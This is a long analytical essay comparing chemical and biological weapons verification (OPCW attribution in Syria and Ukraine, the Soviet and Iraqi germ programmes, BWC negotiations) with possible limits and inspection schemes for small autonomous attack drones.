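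The nerve agent attack in Salisbury came four months later, and in April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. Britain and its allies took the question to a special session of the OPCW's full membership, where a two-thirds majority is enough and no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The voting rule matters to states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They now negotiate in the CCW, which decides by consensus, so Russia could have blocked the same proposal there on its own.

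The investigators' latest report, from January 2026, shows what naming an attacker involves. On the evening of 1 October 2016 a yellow gas cylinder hit a cave system near the town of Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people. The investigators worked on the case from March 2024 to December 2025, and the new Syrian authorities gave them access to the country and to original documents. They found "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, to believe that the cylinder came from a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a unit of Assad's air force. Of the seven incidents they have investigated, including this one, they have blamed the Syrian government for six and Islamic State for one.

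The answer took more than nine years. By then the government responsible no longer existed, so the report came too late to change its conduct, though it could still help a prosecutor.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The 2018 decision gave the OPCW a standing mandate to name attackers only in Syria. Arias told the Executive Council that members would have to decide case by case for any other country. He said the OPCW has "no authority to act on its own initiative" on allegations from Sudan's civil war. So Ukraine, which accuses Russia of thousands of gas attacks, has had to do most of the investigating itself.

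Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that it had recorded 9,905 cases between February 2023 and June 2025, and that 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care. By November 2026 its count had reached about 14,000, including 3,000 cases in which troops needed medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). These are one side's figures, and Ukraine did not specify the type of munition in most of the cases up to mid-2025.

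OPCW laboratories have confirmed much less, but their findings are solid. In November 2024 two of them found CS in a grenade and a soil sample, the first confirmation of a riot-control gas in a combat zone in Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2024). Three months later the OPCW announced CS in nine more samples, from four grenade shells and from soil and plants beside a dugout. The OPCW blamed neither side (The Moscow Times, 2025).

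The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies this and makes the same accusation against Ukraine. Vesti.ru, a Russian state outlet, reported the Russian envoy's claim that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin twice in 2026. The OPCW's published results from Ukraine show only CS. Russia requested a technical assistance visit of its own in July 2025, and eight months later Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the terms.

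In November 2026 Ukraine published a 79-page investigation which concluded that a Mavic 3, a commercial quadcopter, had dropped a Russian-made grenade containing CS, a tear gas, on a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Laboratories had identified the gas, but to show who dropped it, the investigators relied on the grenade itself and a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW reviewed how they had collected samples, examined digital evidence and kept track of who handled it, and found their procedures consistent with its own. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks* (2026) points out that the OPCW endorsed the process but did not itself make the accusation. Ukrainian prosecutors have since named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect in a series of at least seven such attacks.

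Russia's envoy replied that the report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons and asked that the OPCW's procedures be used to identify the perpetrators (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). By then, investigators had spent two years on a grenade from one of some 14,000 alleged cases.

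### How far the comparison with drones goes

Russia's envoy attacked the video, which is the weakest part of the case. The chemical evidence is harder to dispute because the OPCW can split a sample between laboratories in different countries, and each can repeat the test. Chemical evidence can also last a long time in the ground. Nerve agents break down into distinctive substances, and inspectors in Syria were still finding traces of them in 2025.

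Small autonomous drones offer much weaker evidence. A laboratory can identify the camera and computer in a drone's wreckage, but those parts are legal. The software that makes the drone illegal leaves no trace in the soil at the depot where a crew loaded it. If investigators recover a program from a wreck, the accused state can say the accuser planted it, and a second laboratory cannot settle the dispute by repeating a test. Occasionally wreckage is stronger evidence. Russian V2U drones that had no modem, for example, could not have received an operator's orders.

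The tear gas CS is the closest chemical equivalent to a drone, because it is legal for some users and illegal for others. Yet its use is easier to judge. If CS comes from an enemy grenade in a front-line trench, somebody has broken the treaty, whatever the attacker intended. Drone wreckage in the same trench proves only that an attack took place, which is lawful in war. Investigators would still have to find out whether a person chose the target.

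The second feature of chemical weapons that helps inspectors is their bulk. An army that wanted to fight with gas needed hundreds or thousands of tonnes of it, plants to make it, and guarded stores for shells that corroded and leaked. Destroying the weapons was slow and expensive, and a state that had done so could not quickly rebuild its arsenal. None of this applies to autonomous drones, and a state that deleted its targeting software in front of inspectors could restore it from a copy the same day.

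Chemical inspectors miss small quantities, as the Salisbury poisoning showed. This gap is tolerable because a perfume bottle of nerve agent can kill someone but is far too little to fight a war with. The equivalent gap for drones is more dangerous, because five shipping containers are about as easy to overlook and, on the rough assumptions used earlier, the drones inside could kill 2,500 people.

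Chemical weapons differ most clearly from small drones in their military value. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed past attempts to restrict weapons and concluded that military value is the most important factor in whether states want to give a weapon up. Gas had little military value. It caused only about 1 per cent of military deaths in the First World War, it drifted with the wind, and troops with masks and suits could keep fighting. By the time states agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and the Soviet Union had already decided to get rid of most of their stocks.

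The exceptions support the argument, because the treaty did not stop two armies that found gas useful. Assad's forces used chlorine and sarin on people who mostly had no masks. Russian troops have reportedly used gas grenades to drive Ukrainians out of dugouts so that ordinary weapons could kill them. Reuters' *Ukraine war* quotes the US State Department's view that the aim was "tactical gains on the battlefield". Small drones are useful for many tasks, and autonomy makes them more useful wherever jamming is heavy. Under a ban, armies would therefore have to give up a weapon they want, and inspections would be far weaker than those for chemical weapons, which most armies had stopped wanting.

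Scharre and Lamberth also argue that a ban works best when the line is simple, and "no gas" is a very simple rule. Banning tear gas in war helps keep it simple, since soldiers in a cloud of gas cannot wait for a laboratory test to find out whether it is CS or something worse. "No small attack drones" would be equally clear, but no army now fighting with them would accept it. If the rule were "no drones that choose their own targets," soldiers under attack could not tell whether it had been broken.

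This matters because, in their view, armies in the middle of a war hold back mainly for fear of reprisal. Soldiers under a gas attack know about it within minutes, and their own side can answer in kind. An army that planned to use autonomous drones only if the enemy used them first often could not tell whether the enemy had.

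## What does the biological weapons treaty teach?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, joined it, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Other governments learned how big the programme was only after the head of a Soviet institute defected in 1989. Iraq hid a smaller programme in the early 1990s, and UN inspectors with extraordinary powers took about four years to expose it.

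### A ban without inspectors

Talks on banning chemical and biological weapons together had stalled by 1968, when Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. The following year President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Most governments did not think they were giving up much, so they could sign a ban they had no means of checking.

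The treaty forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Under this general-purpose criterion, which is two decades older than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The text does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned, but in 1996 the members agreed that the treaty also bans use.

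A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, which may order an investigation. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so nobody complained to the Council about the Soviet Union. Members have used the procedure only once, in October 2022, when Russia asked the Council to investigate laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. Russia and China voted for the investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

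Members can also call a meeting to discuss a suspicion. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft the year before. The United States replied that the aircraft had released smoke so that a Cuban airliner could see it. The members who examined the case could not reach a firm conclusion, citing its technical complexity and the time that had passed.

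Since 1987 the members have also exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are not legally binding, and fewer than half the members sent one in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures* (Shearer and colleagues, 2024). Participation has improved a little since then. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) records that 106 members reported in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. The treaty had 189 members by then (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025), so more than two in five had not sent that year's report.

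The treaty's support unit in Geneva collects the reports that do arrive, but nobody has the job of analysing them. The unit has four staff, one of them in a temporary post. Members last revised the reporting forms in 2011, according to a United Nations briefing. An honest report can still reassure a neighbour, but a state that is breaking the treaty can leave out the relevant laboratory, as the Soviet Union did from the first year.

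### The Soviet programme

In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. Some of its institutes did make them, but tens of thousands of people at Biopreparat and in the army's own laboratories secretly worked on turning diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

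The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, and the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but it could not send anyone to look. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban, studied the Soviet account in the 1980s and found it plausible.

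Meselson changed his mind after he was able to visit. In 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the first days of April 1979. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The work settled the question, but it appeared in 1994, fifteen years after the leak and three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

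The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described an organisation much larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

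The visitors saw chambers for testing clouds of germs and far more production equipment than the official explanations required. Their hosts denied everything and refused or delayed access to some rooms. The team left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, but it might have accepted the cover story if it had not already known what to look for.

Soviet experts visited American sites in return that December. One of them was Ken Alibek, then the deputy head of Biopreparat, who had long believed that the United States was running a secret programme. He later wrote that he saw nothing to support this, and that his superiors wanted the delegation to report otherwise. He left for the United States in 1992 and became the second major source on the Soviet programme. His earlier belief shows another weakness of a treaty without inspections. The United States had given up its germ weapons but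 had no good way to prove this to the people building the Soviet ones.

President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the army had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to the programme. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another, starting with civilian ones, and to let visitors take samples and interview staff. British and American teams visited four more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in Britain and the United States, including a plant owned by the drug company Pfizer.

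Visits to military laboratories were supposed to come next, but they never happened. Russia would not open its main military sites and complained that the Western teams treated visits as inspections of a guilty party. The three governments argued about the rules until the process ended in the mid-1990s. The earlier visits had helped to confirm what Biopreparat had been, but they could not show that the army had stopped its offensive work. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

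### The inspections in Iraq

The UN Special Commission, which inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, had powers that no treaty gives. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the ceasefire required it to let inspectors go anywhere, question anyone, take samples and install cameras. The inspectors also had helicopters and photographs from an American spy plane.

Iraq first denied having a biological weapons programme, then admitted only to some research. The programme's main factory, Al Hakam, stood in the desert south-west of Baghdad, with guards and widely spaced buildings. Iraq said the factory made animal feed. Inspectors visited it from 1991 and had doubts, but the same fermenters can make either feed or anthrax, and Iraq had removed the most incriminating evidence.

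The inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme by tracing its purchases. Foreign suppliers' records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Iraq said that the health ministry had ordered too much, but the medium had come in large drums, and hospitals buy it in small packs because it spoils after opening. Iraq could account for only part of the medium. On 1 July 1995 it admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, though it denied putting them into weapons.

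Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, the government admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it led inspectors to a chicken farm that held boxes of weapons documents. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

Iraq had admitted the production programme before the defector left, although people often credit him with the whole discovery. Intrusive inspections worked in this case, with help from intelligence agencies and suppliers, but no government would accept such inspections unless it had just lost a war.

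Even these inspectors could not prove that nothing remained. Iraq said it had destroyed its germ weapons in 1991, but it had done so secretly and kept poor records. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team found no stocks and concluded that Iraq probably had destroyed them. One of the main sources for the opposite view was an Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories and later admitted he had made them up.

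Drones were part of the same mistake. In October 2002 an American intelligence assessment said that Iraq's small uncrewed aircraft were probably meant for biological attack. The US Air Force's intelligence staff, who knew most about such aircraft, disagreed, saying they were probably meant mainly for reconnaissance. The search after the invasion supported the Air Force's view. Analysts had known that the aircraft existed and roughly how far they could fly, but could not tell from this what Iraq wanted them for.

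### The attempt to add verification

The discoveries of the early 1990s persuaded many members that the treaty needed inspections. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts assessed 21 possible measures on technical grounds alone. Some, such as satellite photography and reviews of scientific papers, could be done remotely. Others required people on site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or carry out continuous monitoring.

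The experts found that no single measure would be enough. Satellite images cannot show what is growing in a fermenter, and sampling can miss a germ removed the week before. The experts thought combinations of measures could work better, because a country that cheated would have to keep its purchases, records, staff statements and samples consistent with one another. Inspectors caught Iraq in roughly this way, by finding inconsistencies in such evidence.

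Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 210 pages. Under it, members would declare their biological defence sites, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation in The Hague would make a limited number of visits to randomly chosen declared sites, with two weeks' notice. It could also investigate a suspicious site or an alleged attack if a member asked and the organisation's council allowed it.

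On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. He gave three main reasons. First, the protocol would not catch cheats, because so many ordinary laboratories and factories could make weapons and a visit would rarely show which ones did. Second, it would put American biological defence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets at risk. Third, the United States feared that other members would use the protocol to attack its export controls.

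European governments and other supporters replied that declarations and visits would make cheating harder, though nobody had promised they would always detect it. They added that a false declaration would give other states something specific to challenge. The draft already let a host cover equipment and restrict access to protect secrets. Supporters also complained that the United States now called the visits too weak after demanding many of the limits on them itself.

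The American government was probably right that the visits would seldom have caught a careful cheat, since two weeks is long enough to clean a fermenter. But this is a better argument for a stronger protocol than for none, and the United States did not want a stronger one because it would have exposed more secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. Here, the most powerful member had the most to hide, even if its work was lawful.

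Some of that work became public in September 2001, when the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. Officials said the project was defensive and legal because they needed to understand the threat. Some lawyers thought the treaty bans building such a device for any reason. A foreign inspector who found the bomblet would have had only the officials' word about its purpose.

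That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's defence laboratory, who killed himself before he could stand trial. A scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a site that the protocol would have required the United States to declare, and a visitor would have found that it was there legally.

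### The working group of 2022

Members took 21 years to agree to discuss verification again. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus and had 60 working days to finish. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes its instructions to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" and preferably to finish before the end of 2025.

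It missed that target. The December 2025 session ended without an agreed report (Guthrie, 2025). By August 2026 most members supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Less than a year earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

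The hardest disputes were about trade rather than inspections. Some members want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on these transfers as deeply contested. A member that cares mainly about trade can hold up an agreement on verification until it gets the trade terms it wants.

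Even so, by the end of the August session the members had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, including nearly all the paragraphs on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But none of the agreed text counts unless the members accept the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

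The text would set up another working group to discuss inspections, but would not create any. In the October 2025 draft, the group would consider compulsory declarations, site visits, investigations and a possible permanent agency. It would report to the review conference after next, which members expect to hold in 2032. If everything goes to plan, they will start deciding on verification then, 57 years after the treaty came into force.

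The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and had five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that a path towards verification was still under discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the members to agree that week and warned that AI was making destructive uses of biology more accessible. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that he also noted the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance.

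The drone talks in the CCW have the same consensus rule as the BWC and some of the same members. Unlike the BWC's members, they have no existing ban to strengthen. But the BWC's history suggests that if countries agree a drone ban first, they may struggle to add inspections later.

### Investigating alleged use

No veto can stop one kind of investigation into biological attacks. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to look into an alleged chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can then send a team drawn from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. The General Assembly called for this arrangement in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, and the Security Council backed it in 1988.

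The best-known case is the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013. A UN team already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations reached the area within five days. It measured the angles at which rockets had hit the ground, took samples from soil and victims, and reported within a month that somebody had used sarin. The team had no mandate to name the attacker, but the angles helped others work out where the rockets had come from.

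The Secretary-General has never used the procedure for a biological attack, which would be harder to investigate than a chemical one. Sarin victims collapse within minutes, so it is clear that something has happened. People with anthrax or plague fall ill days later, perhaps in another city, and investigators must first find out whether the outbreak is natural. They also need permission to enter the country. A government will usually give it if its country was attacked by another, but may not if it attacked its own people.

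The rules for these investigations date from 1990 and are now disputed. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked Guterres to organise a review, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). The request seems reasonable, since genetic analysis has changed greatly since 1990. But a review would also give governments a chance to add conditions to a procedure they can't currently veto, and several of the countries asking for it have reason to want that.

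This arrangement is a useful model for a drone treaty because it is in place before anyone needs it. The experts have trained, the laboratories have practised on test samples, and states don't have to argue again about who should investigate each time a request is made. A similar list of drone and software specialists would cost little, but the specialists would still need wreckage or records that could show who chose the target.

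### Drones as a means of delivery

The BWC already bans means of delivery designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. A micro-drone designed for this would therefore be illegal in all 189 member states, whether a person or software steered it, without a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

In their July 2025 article on the Chinese robotic mosquito, Giordano and DiEuliis warn that insect-sized drones might be able to deliver biological or chemical agents, and that such an attack would be hard to detect and easy to deny. They call for better detection, protected buildings, faster medical responses and new international agreements.

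This claim is about a future risk, and no case is cited of anyone building or testing such a weapon. The smallest flying robots can barely lift their own batteries. The concern is still not foolish, because it does not depend on insect-sized machines, and larger drones do not have this limit.

The treaty bans only equipment "designed" to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes, so an ordinary drone does not become illegal because somebody could misuse it. An inspector looking at one would face the same problem as the analysts who misjudged Iraq's drones. The agent is usually better evidence than the aircraft, since a state has to make or obtain it, and that work may leave traces even when the drone shows no sign of its purpose.

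The working group may eventually take this up. According to a United Nations transcript, the members agreed in August 2026 that the proposed group on verification should discuss equipment and means of delivery, as well as germs and toxins.

### What carries over to drones

A germ weapons plant and a drone workshop can both be small and ordinary. Iraq's Al Hakam plant passed for an animal feed factory for four years, even though inspectors visited it. Targeting software could be easier to hide, because developers could write it in any office and would have no fermenters to explain or residue to clean up before an inspection. The kind of purchases that exposed Iraq's program would also reveal less, because legal drones use the same small computers.

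Both bans also depend on intent. The intent of a germ programme often becomes clear as it nears a usable weapon, because making a vaccine doesn't require an anthrax-filled warhead. But all attack drones carry warheads, and the illegal step would be to let the software choose the target. The best evidence of that would be orders, training manuals and tests in which no operator approved the strike. This evidence is in files and people's memories, so spies and defectors would be more useful than inspectors with measuring equipment.

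How useful informants are depends partly on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider has a one in 100,000 chance of telling a foreign government in any year. If 30,000 people know about a programme, the chance that at least one of them talks within fifteen years is about 99 per cent. If only 50 software developers know, it is less than 1 per cent. The real odds are unknown, and many Biopreparat workers did not know what their work was for, but a small team is more likely to keep a secret than a large organisation.

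The training and planning that Kallenborn described could create thousands of insiders before a state used its autonomous drones on a large scale. Defectors can lie, as Curveball did, so their accounts need checking against purchases, test flights or intercepted messages. In a war, the other side would also capture some of the crews, who could describe their orders, but by then the army would probably have used the weapons already.

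## Could a limit on the drones themselves be checked?

Inspectors could check a ban on small armed drones far better than a ban on autonomous ones, because they can see a warhead and measure a wingspan. But armies that fight with small drones are very unlikely to give them up, and the narrower rules they might accept are much harder to check.

Scharre and Lamberth describe four ways to check limits on military AI. States could inspect the software, limit physical features that outsiders can see, set rules for behavior that others can observe, or control the computer chips. Each could be applied to small drones.

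| Option | What a state declares | What inspectors look at | What they miss | Cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect software | Drone types, depots, approved programs | Code, and drones picked from the stock | Programs loaded after the visit | Rivals may learn how to jam or fool its drones |
| Limit physical features | Permitted armed drones and unarmed look-alikes | Size, weight, warheads, release gear | Civilian drones that crews could arm later | It gives up a useful weapon and opens its depots |
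| Set rules for behaviour | Exercises and patrol areas | What the drones do in view of others | Anything done in secret or after an update | Rivals see its tactics |
| Control computing hardware | Purchases and stocks of chips | Customs records, serial numbers, installed chips | Old stock, smuggled chips, civilian computers | Its civilian industry faces delays and paperwork |

Scharre and Lamberth call software inspection a weak solution because a state can load new software after a visit. They suggest that continuous monitoring or building the permitted function into hardware might help. For instance, a manufacturer could wire the detonator to the radio receiver so that the charge can't arm without an operator's signal. An inspector could confirm this in a few minutes, but a soldier with a soldering iron could undo it almost as fast. Soldiers would have good reason to do so, because the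 drone would be useless wherever jamming cut the link.

Rules on behaviour work best for machines that rivals meet in peacetime. Scharre and Lamberth's example is a rule for how uncrewed warships should act near other ships. Governments could similarly agree to keep armed drones away from a border, and border guards would notice a breach. But checking such a rule wouldn't show who picks the targets, and the rule would probably not survive a war. Earlier limits allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others, and in wartime states went on to attack the forbidden ones too.

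### A ban on all small armed drones

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states that fear swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all weaponised small drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties took this approach to missiles. Negotiators were mainly worried about nuclear warheads, which are hard to see, so they banned or limited whole classes of missiles, including some that carried ordinary explosives.

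If all small armed drones were banned, inspectors would need to find only one to prove a violation, whereas even ten thousand attack drones in a depot would not prove one if only autonomy were illegal. A production line for drone warheads or a school for attack pilots would also be strong evidence. Changing the software before a visit would not help a state hide a violation. Inspectors could check drones with tape measures and scales, and experts from either side could repeat the measurements. Fujimoto and Benz identify this kind of independent physical check as the basis of nuclear verification.

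Breakout would also take longer than changing software. According to CNTR Monitor's *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), Russia and Ukraine used several tens of thousands of small attack drones in 2023, and early in 2024 Ukraine announced plans to build a million that year. Even a country at war, with foreign help and plenty of civilian parts, needed about a year to expand on that scale, so rivals would have time to respond.

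Civilian drones are the main gap in such a ban. A camera drone and an explosive charge can be stored in separate buildings until a soldier tapes them together. Inspectors could search for purpose-made warheads and release gear, and could ask why an army needs 50,000 camera drones, but they couldn't rule out a few thousand quick conversions. Armed groups can also convert civilian drones, and the World Economic Forum (2022) called for measures to stop them from turning very large numbers of civilian products into weapons.

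A badly worded ban might also miss the most common weapon, a four-rotor drone with a charge tied to it. Governments report arms transfers to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Armed uncrewed systems* quotes the Register's category for uncrewed helicopters. The category covers machines that attack with weapons such as air-to-surface munitions and have "an integrated fire control and aiming system". The four-rotor drone has no such system, so a government could argue that it doesn't need to report transfers of these drones.

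Russia and the United States had a similar argument over the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Russia said that large American attack drones were in effect banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that drones were "two-way, reusable systems". By that reasoning, a one-way attack drone wouldn't count as a drone. CNTR Monitor adds that governments rarely choose technical definitions without a political motive.

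### Where to draw the line

In the early 2010s Altmann argued for banning armed uncrewed vehicles of nearly every kind, though he doubted governments would agree. As a fallback, he proposed banning all uncrewed vehicles smaller than 20 to 50 cm, armed or unarmed, military or civilian, with narrow exceptions for jobs such as searching collapsed buildings. States would also cap the numbers of larger armed vehicles. Including civilian machines would make the ban easier to check, because an inspector who found a tiny drone would rarely have to work out what it was for.

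The choice between 20 and 50 cm matters much more now than it did then. The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a little under half a metre across, so a 20 cm limit would leave it legal and a 50 cm limit would outlaw it. The 50 cm limit would also outlaw most of the camera drones people buy for weddings and roof inspections.

For larger drones, Altmann wanted to build on the treaty that capped tanks and aircraft in Europe. The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft mentions neither crew nor size, so read literally, it would have required a country at its ceiling to scrap a fighter jet for every small armed fixed-wing drone it bought. Altmann expected governments to ask for a separate category with a ceiling in the thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands. An analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2025) puts the combined drone purchases of NATO members through 2025 in the tens of thousands,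 so those countries could probably have accepted such a limit, though Russia and Ukraine could not have.

Numerical limits on large weapons can last. *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans* (Djokic, 2025) reports that Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia still carry out a 1996 agreement that limits major weapons and provides for verification, despite rising tension in the region. A cap on small drones would be much harder to check.

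In *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, Altmann and Suter (2023) prefer bans on autonomous attack and on swarms of autonomous armed systems, regardless of size. If states refuse, Altmann and Suter recommend limits on swarms and a minimum size for armed drones, or at the very least caps on how many small drones a state may hold. Their first choice deals most directly with the decision to kill, but it is also the hardest to check before an attack.

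Stuart Russell's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes another compromise, which supporters and opponents of a ban discussed at the physicist Max Tegmark's house in Boston in late 2019. Autonomous weapons would need a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would rule out small anti-personnel weapons but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell compares it to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams and still roughly holds.

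A minimum size would make it harder to hide enough drones for a massacre. Russell imagines a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and thinks a shipping container could hold a million of them. A container holds about 2,000 of today's boxed attack drones, so an attacker who had to use these larger drones would need about 500 times as many containers for the same number of drones.

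But the Boston compromise would restrict only autonomous weapons. Remotely operated drones below the limit would stay legal, so inspectors would still have to examine their software. And if the minimum payload were close to 400 grams, Russia's V2U, with a warhead of up to 3 kg, would be legal too. Russell himself calls the idea "far from ideal". Adopting it would mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill, and he expects a black market and constant pressure from manufacturers to lower the limit.

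### Why armies resist

Small drones are cheap for the damage they do. CNTR Monitor reports that six to ten were enough, on average, to destroy a Russian tank. At about $500 each, that is $3,000 to $5,000 per tank. A ban would hurt the poorer or outgunned side most, since it has the fewest shells and aircraft to use instead. In January 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Drones and new systems of warfare*, on the EU's need to adapt to drone warfare. Few governments that are trying to catch up will want to give up these weapons.

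A ban would also need many countries to sign it. TU Dortmund's survey found 129 types of small and very small drones from 27 countries, even though it left out hobby aircraft. Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control gets harder as more countries have to take part.

The Brussels Times' *Europe faces the drone threat* (2025) is more hopeful about limits on how states use drones. It points out that Ukraine had hit 21 of Russia's 38 large oil refineries, so both countries are vulnerable, and that they have already made deals on grain and prisoners. That might well lead them to promise to spare each other's refineries or power stations. Each side would know if the other broke such a promise, but neither would have to give up any drones.

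Armed micro-drones are the best candidate for an outright ban. Hardly any exist, so armies would not have to retrain or replace anything. Scharre and Lamberth note that new weapons can be easier to ban for this reason, although some states hesitate to give up a weapon before they know what it is worth. They credit the success of the ban on blinding lasers partly to its narrowness, since it still allowed lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A narrow ban on armed micro-drones could likewise allow unarmed scouts such as the Black Hornet. But armed micro-drones are the easiest weapon to hide, and an inspector might struggle to tell one from a scout.

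### Export controls on drones and parts

Robert Trager, a political scientist, suggests preventing the spread of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that major powers won't agree to give up militarily important technology. Export controls are the usual way to limit the spread of weapons. They could slow a country's production, and suppliers' records might also show how many weapons it was making.

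Existing controls barely cover small attack drones. At the webinar *Drones in Modern Conflict*, the arms control specialist George Moore named only two agreements that apply to transfers of drone technology, both voluntary. The Missile Technology Control Regime mainly covers large, long-range systems. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers drones that can stay up for at least half an hour and handle strong wind, but most attack quadcopters can't stay up that long. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* confirms that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

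Export rules are also getting looser. CENJOWS's *The US Reinterpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime* describes how the United States began in September 2025 to treat advanced military drones as ordinary military aircraft, which makes them easier to export. These drones are much larger than quadcopters, but a country that is relaxing controls on them is unlikely to lead a campaign for controls on smaller ones.

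The record of sanctions on Russia is discouraging, because they probably raised its costs but did not stop drone production. American companies had supplied most of the processors and memory chips that Bondar traced in Russian drones. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engines for Russia's long-range Garpiya attack drone had been shipped as "industrial refrigeration units".

China could do much more, because it makes most of the world's small drone motors, batteries and cameras. It has required export licences for some drone engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment since September 2023, and a year later it banned exports of civilian drones for military use. Chinese parts have kept reaching both armies in Ukraine. But losing a major supplier can disrupt production, at least for a while. When China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration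 batteries to one per drone and expected to wait months for a new supplier.

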